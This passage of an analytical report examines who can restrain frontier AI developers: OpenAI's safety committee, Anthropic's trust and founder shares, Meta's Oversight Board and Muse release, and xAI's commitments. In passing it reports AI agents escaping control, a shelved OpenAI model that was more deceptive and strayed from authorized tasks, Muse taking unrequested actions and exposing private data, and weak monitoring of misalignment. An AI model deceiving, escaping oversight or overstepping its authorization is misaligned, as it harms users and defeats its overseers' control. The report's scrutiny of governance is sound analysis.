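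It is harder to say how much the committee constrained management, because Kolter did not identify the models or the length of the delays in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes. A three-day wait for a test result would hardly affect the business, but a three-month delay could cost billions of dollars. The lack of pushback could mean that management respected the committee's authority, or that its requests were easy to accept. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant. Two accepted requests fall far short of the overreach that Fried and Reiter fear from directors whom investors cannot remove.

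The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and tests of a new model, Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Management was therefore following a rule that OpenAI had adopted before knowing how inconvenient it would be.

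OpenAI also went beyond that rule. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Among the new safeguards, monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitored. OpenAI did not mention the SSC in the announcement or explain who decided on the pause. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to the police, so OpenAI was under outside pressure too.

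OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, and the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI was supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained at the start of September that OpenAI had not done so and was improvising Astra's protections.

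The committee had good reason to use its power to hold Astra back until OpenAI had written down the standard it was supposed to meet. The committee may have examined the improvised safeguards and found them sufficient, or it may have asked for changes that OpenAI never announced. Without the committee's records, outsiders cannot tell whether it reviewed the release carefully.

The second pause began after the escape on 20 September and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Management already seemed open to slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting earlier that month at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and pausing training can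 free up computers for customers. The pause may therefore have been less disruptive than it would have been at another time, and Altman might well have chosen it without any committee.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger sign that safety tests could change OpenAI's plans, because the company had intended to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Jain is part of management's staff, so the public evidence suggests that management was applying its own standard. A deceptive model could also have embarrassed OpenAI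 with customers and regulators, particularly after the summer's incidents. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Altman and his colleagues may have made all these choices partly because they knew the committee could step in, or they may not have thought about the committee at all. The decisions are evidence that OpenAI sometimes slows down for safety, but they are very weak evidence about who can make it do so.

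### Departures and new rules

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure in July, days before the Hugging Face attack.

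The part-time committee relies on the people who test models and write up the results. It is not public whether Robinson took his concerns to the committee or whether it interviewed him when he left. He would have been an especially good source for directors who wanted an account of the company that management had not approved. Still, employees resign for many reasons, and one person's judgment doesn't settle whether OpenAI is safe.

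OpenAI has started to put more of its reasoning in writing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI hopes to develop these documents into safety cases, the structured arguments that industries such as aviation use to show that a risk is acceptable. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also says that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

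These changes could address the committee's biggest weakness, its dependence on information that has already reached senior managers. A written safety case would give Kolter and Christiano specific claims to challenge before a training run, rather than a summary afterwards. This requires the committee to receive the documents in time and have someone who can check them. The company also wrote the new rules, so management could relax them later unless the committee insists on approving such changes.

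### The critics' grades and OpenAI's answer

The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its evidence about the boards is strong. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and the critics add that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. D'Angelo was a member of the safety committee in 2024.

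Some of the evidence for its safety grade is weaker. The critics say OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024. They also accuse OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from one statement of its mission, but the memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's legal charter, and the company's directors must follow that mission on safety matters. The charge that OpenAI closed its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack is more serious, because the team worked on the kind of risk the attack exposed.

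OpenAI calls its structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It can point to a nonprofit that appoints every director, a committee that has delayed releases, and a new member who says openly that the industry is on a dangerous path. OpenAI also published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, including its failure to act on early signs, and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its models behaved.

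Much of the disagreement is about facts that OpenAI could publish. Not For Private Gain has asked it to release the board resolution that defines the committee's powers, the relevant parts of the approval contract, and the dates and reasons for each delay. The coalition also wants to know what the committee heard about the agents' earlier escapes, and when. The memorandum requires the company to publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. That report would be an obvious place for the answers, but the memorandum does not require it to cover the committee's work.

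## Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, was one of the first five trustees of a similar body, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees are separate from the company's board, whereas nine people serve on both of OpenAI's boards. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. But since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders have held most of the general shareholder votes. People disagree about whether this protects the company's mission or mainly protects the founders.

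### The 2023 design

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to rework the legal structure and look for suitable people.

The result was a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe the arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic combine the pursuit of profit with its mission of developing AI responsibly. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so the trust agreement gives the power to enforce it to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

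The trust's main property is Class T stock, which is worth almost nothing but carries the right to elect directors. That right covered one of the company's five directors at first, then two and finally three. Anthropic promised that the trustees would be able to elect a majority within four years, or sooner if the company raised $6 billion. In that case, the right to elect the third director would begin eight months after the board confirmed the total. Investors supplied the money quickly, and the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024.

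Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

Anthropic must also give the Trust advance notice of certain major actions. The charter in force in 2024 required five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. By October 2026 the list included transferring a sufficiently capable AI model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The right to notice doesn't let the Trust block an action, so trustees who disliked a transfer would have to persuade the directors they had elected to stop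 it, or replace those directors, possibly within a few days.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure that executives had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks even if a rival might then release a model first. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

### The failsafe and its critics

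Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Most changes would need the agreement of both the trustees and the shareholders. Before the Trust gained its majority, the directors could agree in place of the shareholders. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement, which Anthropic called a "failsafe".

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, objected in 2024 that outsiders could not tell how much power the Trust had. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he noted that Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority needed to abolish the Trust. If Amazon and Google held much of the voting stock, a few investors might be able to abolish it as soon as it did something they disliked, and that threat alone could discourage the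 trustees from opposing them. He also suspected that Anthropic would have published the trust agreement if its terms were reassuring.

Some readers thought he went too far. One replied that the Trust had limited powers but was not powerless, and that it could clearly appoint directors. Another suggested that Anthropic might instead be keeping the terms secret because they were strong and could make investors worry about a repeat of the OpenAI crisis.

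Stein-Perlman then obtained the company's charter from Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the thresholds for changing the Trust's rights in the charter, which shareholders could do in either of two ways.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All general votes together | 75% | 85% |
| Separate groups, all of which must agree | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the earliest (Series A) preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other preferred stock |

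Three-quarters of the board also had to agree. On a five-member board that means four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to vote to weaken it. The trustees could remove those directors, so such a vote is hard to imagine unless the trustees had lost control of them. But this protection covered only the charter. Stein-Perlman thought most of the shareholders' real power over the Trust probably came from the trust agreement, a separate document.

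A later comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, apparently by Stein-Perlman, withdrew part of the criticism. Someone independent had told him that shareholders' right to enforce the Trust was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke their own rules. He had also tried to work out who held the voting shares, and tentatively found the thresholds "super reasonable". He still worried that the Trust was slow to replace trustees who had left.

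### Who elects whom after the listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. On 22 October, four days before the company published its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

The filing set out five classes of stock.

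| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | One share, held by the co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly suppliers such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
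| T | One share, held by the Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the founders' 50.1% of the general vote is separate from the Trust's power to fill four of the seven board seats. The founders' votes do not count when the Trust fills its seats, and the Trust has no say over the other three.

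The founders could not have kept a majority through ordinary shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes seven roughly equal, modest holdings, which Lichtenberg puts at about 240 million shares each. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, in a public benefit fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4% of the company, and all seven together own about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of that. If each gave away more and kept only 2% of their shares, the minimum for a say over the Class F share, the seven would control half the votes while owning about 0.2% of the company.

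The Class F share keeps its voting power when Anthropic issues more stock. It lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

The Trust's power over its four seats has limits. Zinner's summary of the final prospectus notes that filling one of the four requires approval from someone besides the trustees. A dispute over the trustees' choice of director can also go to an employee vote. In Mowshowitz's interpretation, founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and this vote appears to be one way they could do it.

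Employees are an unusual choice to settle such a dispute. They know more about Anthropic than public shareholders do, and many joined because they care about AI safety. But they also work for the founders and own stock that could lose value in a long delay. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 but overruled the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal way to do something similar without wrecking the company. A trustee who expects to lose such a vote may prefer a candidate the founders already like.

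### Whether investors can still end the Trust

The failsafe seems to have moved or disappeared by autumn 2026. In the charter that Anthropic adopted that September, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. The Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the trustees agreed and several other classes approved by large majorities. The writer presumed that some large majority of shareholders could still dissolve the Trust under the trust agreement, which was not public. Anthropic later adopted another charter for the listing, and it is unclear whether any version of the failsafe survived.

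If the 85% rule did survive, the Class F share changed who can use it. Outside investors now have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot reach 85% or even a majority without the founders. The founders cannot reach it alone either. They would need another 34.9 percentage points out of the 49.9 that Class A holders share, which is about 70% of the Class A votes:

(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 ≈ 0.70

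Amazon and Google would not vote, because their stock has no general voting rights. Stein-Perlman's second route required separate groups of preferred shareholders to each agree. That route has probably lapsed, since preferred stock usually converts to common stock when a company goes public.

The claim that investors can remove the Trust was therefore fair in 2024, but it is out of date if it means investors acting alone. It could still be true if the trust agreement excludes the founders' shares from the vote count. Fried and Reiter wanted investors to be able to remove guardians who go too far. Investors would now almost certainly need the founders' help to do that, and the founders may be the ones the trustees are trying to restrain.

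Ben & Jerry's owner emptied the company's independent board by changing the bylaws. The Trust's right to elect directors, by contrast, is in Anthropic's charter. Under Delaware law, the board must normally propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it. Unless a special rule allows otherwise, a board with four Trust-elected directors could block a change by refusing to propose it, and the founders could block one by voting it down.

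### Three votes

The founders' votes alone would decide whether a shareholder proposal that Anthropic publish the trust agreement passed or failed. If they opposed it, it would get at most 49.9% of the vote, even with the support of every outside shareholder. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. Even if such a proposal passed, it would often be only advice to the board.

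When the founders disagree, a majority of those still at the company decides how the Class F share votes. If all seven remain, any four can cast its entire 50.1% of the vote. If three are in favor, three are against and one abstains, there is no majority, so the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and public investors decide the outcome. For example, if Class A holders favor a proposal by 60% to 40%, their own shares supply 29.94 percentage points in favor and the Class F share adds 30.06, so the proposal passes with 60%.

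The founders keep 50.1% of the votes even as some of them leave. If six remain, a vote among them can split three to three, but if only three remain, two of them can cast the full 50.1%. The founders lose this share only if their number falls below three and stays there for 90 days.

In the third case, the Trust's three directors want to hold back a model and the other three directors do not. On 7 October 2026 the Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The Trust's fourth board seat was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

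A board motion in Delaware normally needs a majority of the directors present, so a tied motion fails. A tie therefore stops the model's release if management needs the board's approval, but lets it proceed if management can go ahead unless the board objects. The second case seems closer to Anthropic's practice, since Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit duty to defer to the board on such a release.

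The charter in force before the listing went further and let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could then have broken ties in his own favor. He would presumably have had a conflict on a motion to dismiss him, but that motion would have failed on a tie anyway. It is unclear whether the tie-break rule survived the listing.

The trustees can avoid all this by filling the seat, because four directors can outvote three under any of these rules. Those four could dismiss a chief executive who is also a founder, and the Class F share gives the founders no vote on that decision. But if the empty seat is the one the trustees need someone else's approval to fill, they may be unable to fill it quickly in a dispute.

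### How the Trust has used its power

The Trust has been slow to use its one clear power, choosing directors.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | The Trust was due to elect its first director |
| December 2023 | Trustee Jason Matheny left |
| April 2024 | Christiano left |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announced the Trust's first director, Jay Kreps |
| November 2024 | The Trust could elect three of five directors |
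| February 2026 | A new charter let it elect four of seven |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joined the board |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigned |
| October 2026 | One director's seat and one trustee's seat were empty |

Going by loops's list of directors, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board only when Narasimhan joined, about 17 months after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority. Kreps left the following month, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest. Before October, the Trust's four seats were all filled for at most seven weeks, and for at least the next four months its directors could tie a board vote but not win one on their own.

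The trustees left the seat open while Anthropic prepared the largest change to its governance since 2023, which suggests that they did not expect to need their majority. There are innocent explanations for the delay. Few people understand AI, have time to oversee a company of this size and have no conflicting business interests, and a search committee of part-time trustees will take longer to fill a seat than a founder would. But the trustees knew that they would lose their majority if the seat was empty, and they could have had a candidate ready or chosen a temporary one.

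Only one of the Trust's first five trustees, its chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined that month. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had introduced as a trustee in January for his background in law and international affairs, was no longer a trustee.

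The trustees are accomplished and have no obvious reason to flatter the company, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That could matter if the trustees had to judge a technical warning that Anthropic's executives rejected. They could hire advisers, but would first need to know there was something to ask about.

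The trustees appoint new members by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms. They must give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of appointments. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic can put an executive there because it is a controlled company. Amodei, a founder, has no vote on the trustees' choice, but she hears about a candidate before the appointment and has time to object. Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

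Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust elected both, so the founders cannot vote them off the board. Narasimhan has useful experience from a career in an industry where regulators demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale. But the committee had only two members, and neither was an AI researcher. OpenAI's committee includes two AI researchers, has a written power to halt a release, and is known to have requested delays twice. No comparable request by Anthropic's committee is public.

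Apart from appointments, no decision at Anthropic can be publicly traced to the Trust. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June 2026 to comply with a government order. The lack of visible influence is partly what one would expect from the Trust's design. Popular AI notes that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and the company had said in 2023 that they would not intervene in ordinary decisions. The trustees also advise the board and executives in private, so advice that executives accept leaves no public record. Still, after three years there is no example of the Trust or its directors making Anthropic do something its founders opposed.

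### The reviews of autumn 2026

Three events in the weeks before the listing gave the directors and trustees an obvious reason to act. The first was a review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

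METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, which led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A safety committee exists to hear this kind of criticism. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capability, the argument gets weaker as models improve. A committee could ask management to fix the monitoring before the next release, or to publish the examples. Whether Narasimhan and Liddell asked for either is not public.

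On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

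Five days later, Anthropic said in an amendment to its stock market filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies when a company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic was about to sell shares when it admitted that its technology had reached a level it had earlier marked as a cause for concern. The admission looks like governance working, but the timing suggests other reasons for it. METR had just published its estimate, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits. The admission also fits Anthropic's commercial plans. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's first filing makes AI that improves AI the core of the business and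 warns that rivals would win if Anthropic failed to achieve it. Investors may have welcomed the news that Anthropic had reached the threshold.

Nothing public indicates that the board or the Trust prompted the statement, set conditions on further development because of it or objected to the redactions, though they may have done any of these privately. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access to evidence that made the company look worse, but executives could have granted that access without pressure from the board. The best evidence of the directors' influence would be a record of what management proposed before they discussed METR's findings and what it did afterwards.

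### Protecting the mission or protecting the founders

Anthropic argues that without the founders' votes, investors would push the company to put profit first. It told investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the Class F share, the founders' tenth of the company would give them little power against large funds, which could elect three directors and back a takeover. The votes let the founders refuse, and because they have promised to give most of their wealth away, they should care less than other shareholders about what a delay would cost. A founder who had kept 2% of his shares would bear only about $280,000 of a $1 billion loss.

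That calculation also supports the critics, because the same freedom would let a founder build a dangerous model before a rival does. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic plays down the danger of the technology and its own willingness to pay for safety in its filing, and that it does not intend to slow down on its own. If the founders have misjudged the risk, public shareholders cannot vote them out, and the large suppliers have no votes.

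The distribution of votes supports Anthropic's account as far as investors are concerned. Investors cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes, and they probably cannot remove the Trust. But the Trust already elected most of the board before the Class F share existed, so investors could not have taken over the board without first removing the Trust. The founders' votes do protect the Trust from that. The votes also give the founders three board seats that investors would otherwise fill and a veto over changes to the charter, which protect the founders as much as the mission.

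Only the Trust can restrain the founders from inside the company. On paper, it has more power over them than independent directors have over Zuckerberg or Musk, because the founders cannot use their shares to vote out the directors it elects. To use that power, the Trust would need four directors who agree, enough information to know when to object, and trustees willing to back those directors against the founders and perhaps against most of the staff. For most of 2026, the Trust had fewer than four directors.

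When the founders leave and the Class F share lapses, public shareholders will control the general vote. The board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which will make it harder to replace quickly. The Trust will still elect a majority of the board. But if the trust agreement still contains the failsafe, investors will be able to use it without anyone else's votes.

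## AI developers controlled by a founder or parent company

Anthropic's trustees can elect most of its board, but nobody has comparable power over Mark Zuckerberg at Meta or Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes. These companies have promised checks on their technology, but whoever controls the company has decided how much power each check has.

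### Zuckerberg's votes

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes at 60.8% on 1 April 2026. He owned about 342 million of the company's 2.54 billion shares, or 13.5%, almost all of which carried ten votes each. He could sell nearly a third of his stake and still have a majority of the votes.

Shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending this arrangement. In 2026 the investment firm NorthStar asked Meta to phase it out within about seven years, noting that 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1.31 billion votes for the proposal and 3.65 billion against, and Zuckerberg alone had 3.42 billion votes. In *Meta AGM Results*, the newsletter writer corpgov recalculated the results without his votes.

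| Proposal in May 2026 | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| End dual-class shares | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection risks of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Tie executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

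The recalculation assumes that Zuckerberg opposed every proposal. He almost certainly did, because none of them received as many votes in favor as he holds. Most outside votes also went against one director, John Elkann, who had missed more than a quarter of his meetings in 2025, but Zuckerberg's votes kept Elkann on the board.

Meta's outside shareholders wanted more power over Zuckerberg, but they did not use their votes to demand more care with AI. Both AI proposals would have failed even without his votes. Some investors may have thought the proposals were badly written or the requested reports pointless, so the results don't show that they oppose safety measures. Still, ending dual-class shares would make it easier to replace Zuckerberg without necessarily making Meta more cautious.

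Eleven of Meta's 12 directors count as independent. In 2025 the board created an audit and privacy committee, which oversees the use of data in AI, and a risk and strategy committee. Dina Powell McCormick left the board that December and is now a Meta executive. There is no evidence that the prospect of the job made her scrutinize management less.

### The Oversight Board

Zuckerberg has given up more power over individual posts than over AI. In 2018 he proposed a kind of supreme court for Facebook's decisions about what people may post. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that the court's charter would let it overrule him. The Oversight Board began taking cases in 2020. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for it, and later added $150 million. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case.

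Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's broader recommendations but can reject them.

In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld the suspension that Facebook had imposed on Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that it had no end date. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook set the suspension at two years. This is a clear case of constraint because the board changed a decision the company had already made publicly, although Facebook still chose the length.

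Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject the board's recommendations. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video it had left up in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

Meta sometimes follows its Oversight Board's policy recommendations, even though they aren't binding. After a case about an altered video of President Joe Biden, the board called Meta's rules on manipulated media incoherent and urged it to label such material instead of relying on removal. Two months later, in April 2024, Meta announced broader labels for AI-generated content and credited the board's advice. Meta had already been planning some AI labels, so the board may have sped up or widened a change that was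 coming. By late 2025 the board had made over 300 recommendations and counted about three-quarters as at least partly carried out or in progress, but that total includes changes Meta might have made anyway.

Meta has made its largest changes to content policy without the board. In January 2025 it announced the end of independent fact-checking in the US and loosened its rules on hateful speech. NorthStar's proposal quotes the board's complaint that Meta acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta did not restore the old system, and in September 2026 it was preparing to test Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, in 16 Latin American countries. The board saw some benefits for free expression but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks, according to the German report *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026).

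The board also criticizes how Meta enforces its rules. In June 2026 it raised "serious questions" about whether users get a fair process when Meta bans their accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In October its co-chairs objected to Meta's handling of an Instagram account for the anti-Trump "No Kings" protests and of content about Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

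The Oversight Board's authority over AI covers only what people post. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it ruled that Meta had to remove a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. It could not have ordered Meta to retrain an AI model or postpone a release. The board's trust and binding rulings make it harder for Zuckerberg to ignore than an ordinary advisory panel. A body with the same protections could oversee AI releases, but Zuckerberg has not created one.

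### The release of Muse

Meta's main safety decision of 2026 concerned Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. In September, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed it for months (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). The Information had earlier described an extensive effort to make Meta's coming agent, which it called Hatch, safe enough to release.

People at Meta disagree about why the delay ended. Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Zuckerberg launched Muse despite remaining safety concerns because he feared falling behind Instinct, a startup with a successful agent. A Meta spokesperson denied that Instinct had changed the company's plans and said the delays had helped Meta get everything right. By November, Muse had taken actions nobody asked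 for. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Meta employees worried Muse was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data.

These problems suggest that the concerns were reasonable, though the delay may have prevented worse problems. On either account, Meta delayed the release for months in a competitive market to work on safety. If the Times is right, Zuckerberg also decided that this work had gone on long enough, despite his staff's objections. It is not public whether the audit and privacy committee reviewed the release or asked for more time.

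Zuckerberg doesn't think AI companies need to slow down together. He argued in September that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to build safely, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). Muse shows a problem with relying on competition. Customers may leave a company if its agent leaks their data, but also if the agent arrives six months late.

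In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He objects to concentrating control of AI in a few institutions and wants billions of people to have powerful AI of their own, so that no government or company dominates. Distributing AI this widely could limit what one company can do to the rest of society. But it would not give anyone at Meta the power to stop a release Zuckerberg wanted, and it could expose more people to an unsafe agent.

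### xAI's changes of legal form

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He set it up as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

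xAI announced a $6 billion investment later that May. Investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but no one has shown that they asked for the change. Losing benefit status probably made little difference to Musk's power, but it shows how easily a controller can undo a commitment when nobody outside the company has to agree.

In March 2025 Musk merged xAI with X, his social network, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. SpaceX took over the combined company in February 2026. Musk was on both sides of each deal. The mergers put xAI's chatbot, Grok, under a much larger company but not a more independent board.

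Before SpaceX went public, Musk held 12.3% of its Class A shares, 93.6% of its Class B shares and 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). He expected to keep 82.4% of the votes after the listing. Wang (2026) reports in *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* that he is also chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Class B holders alone elect most of the directors, and all shareholders elect the rest together. Musk could therefore lose his majority of the combined vote and still choose most of the board, as long as he held most of the Class B votes.

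SpaceX's charter also leaves Musk free to run businesses that compete with it, according to Fortune (2026). If a committee at SpaceX stopped an AI project, he could try to pursue it elsewhere. The ability to move a project gives a controller leverage beyond voting power. In January 2024, when Musk owned much less of Tesla than he wanted, he said publicly that he would rather build AI products outside the company unless he had about 25% of its votes.

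### What became of xAI's safety commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI released a draft in February 2025 that applied only to models not yet in development. It promised a revised version within three months but missed that deadline. In July it launched Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. xAI published the finished framework and a report on Grok 4 in August.

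xAI's framework set some measurable limits, which many such documents do not. One was easy to meet, since a model passed if it lied in fewer than half the trials of a test that put it under pressure to say things it didn't believe.

Around the start of 2026, X users got Grok to make sexualized images of real women and, in some cases, children. CNN reported that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok before the scandal and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, several governments had opened investigations or blocked Grok. If CNN's account is right, people outside the company won a restriction from Musk that his own staff couldn't.

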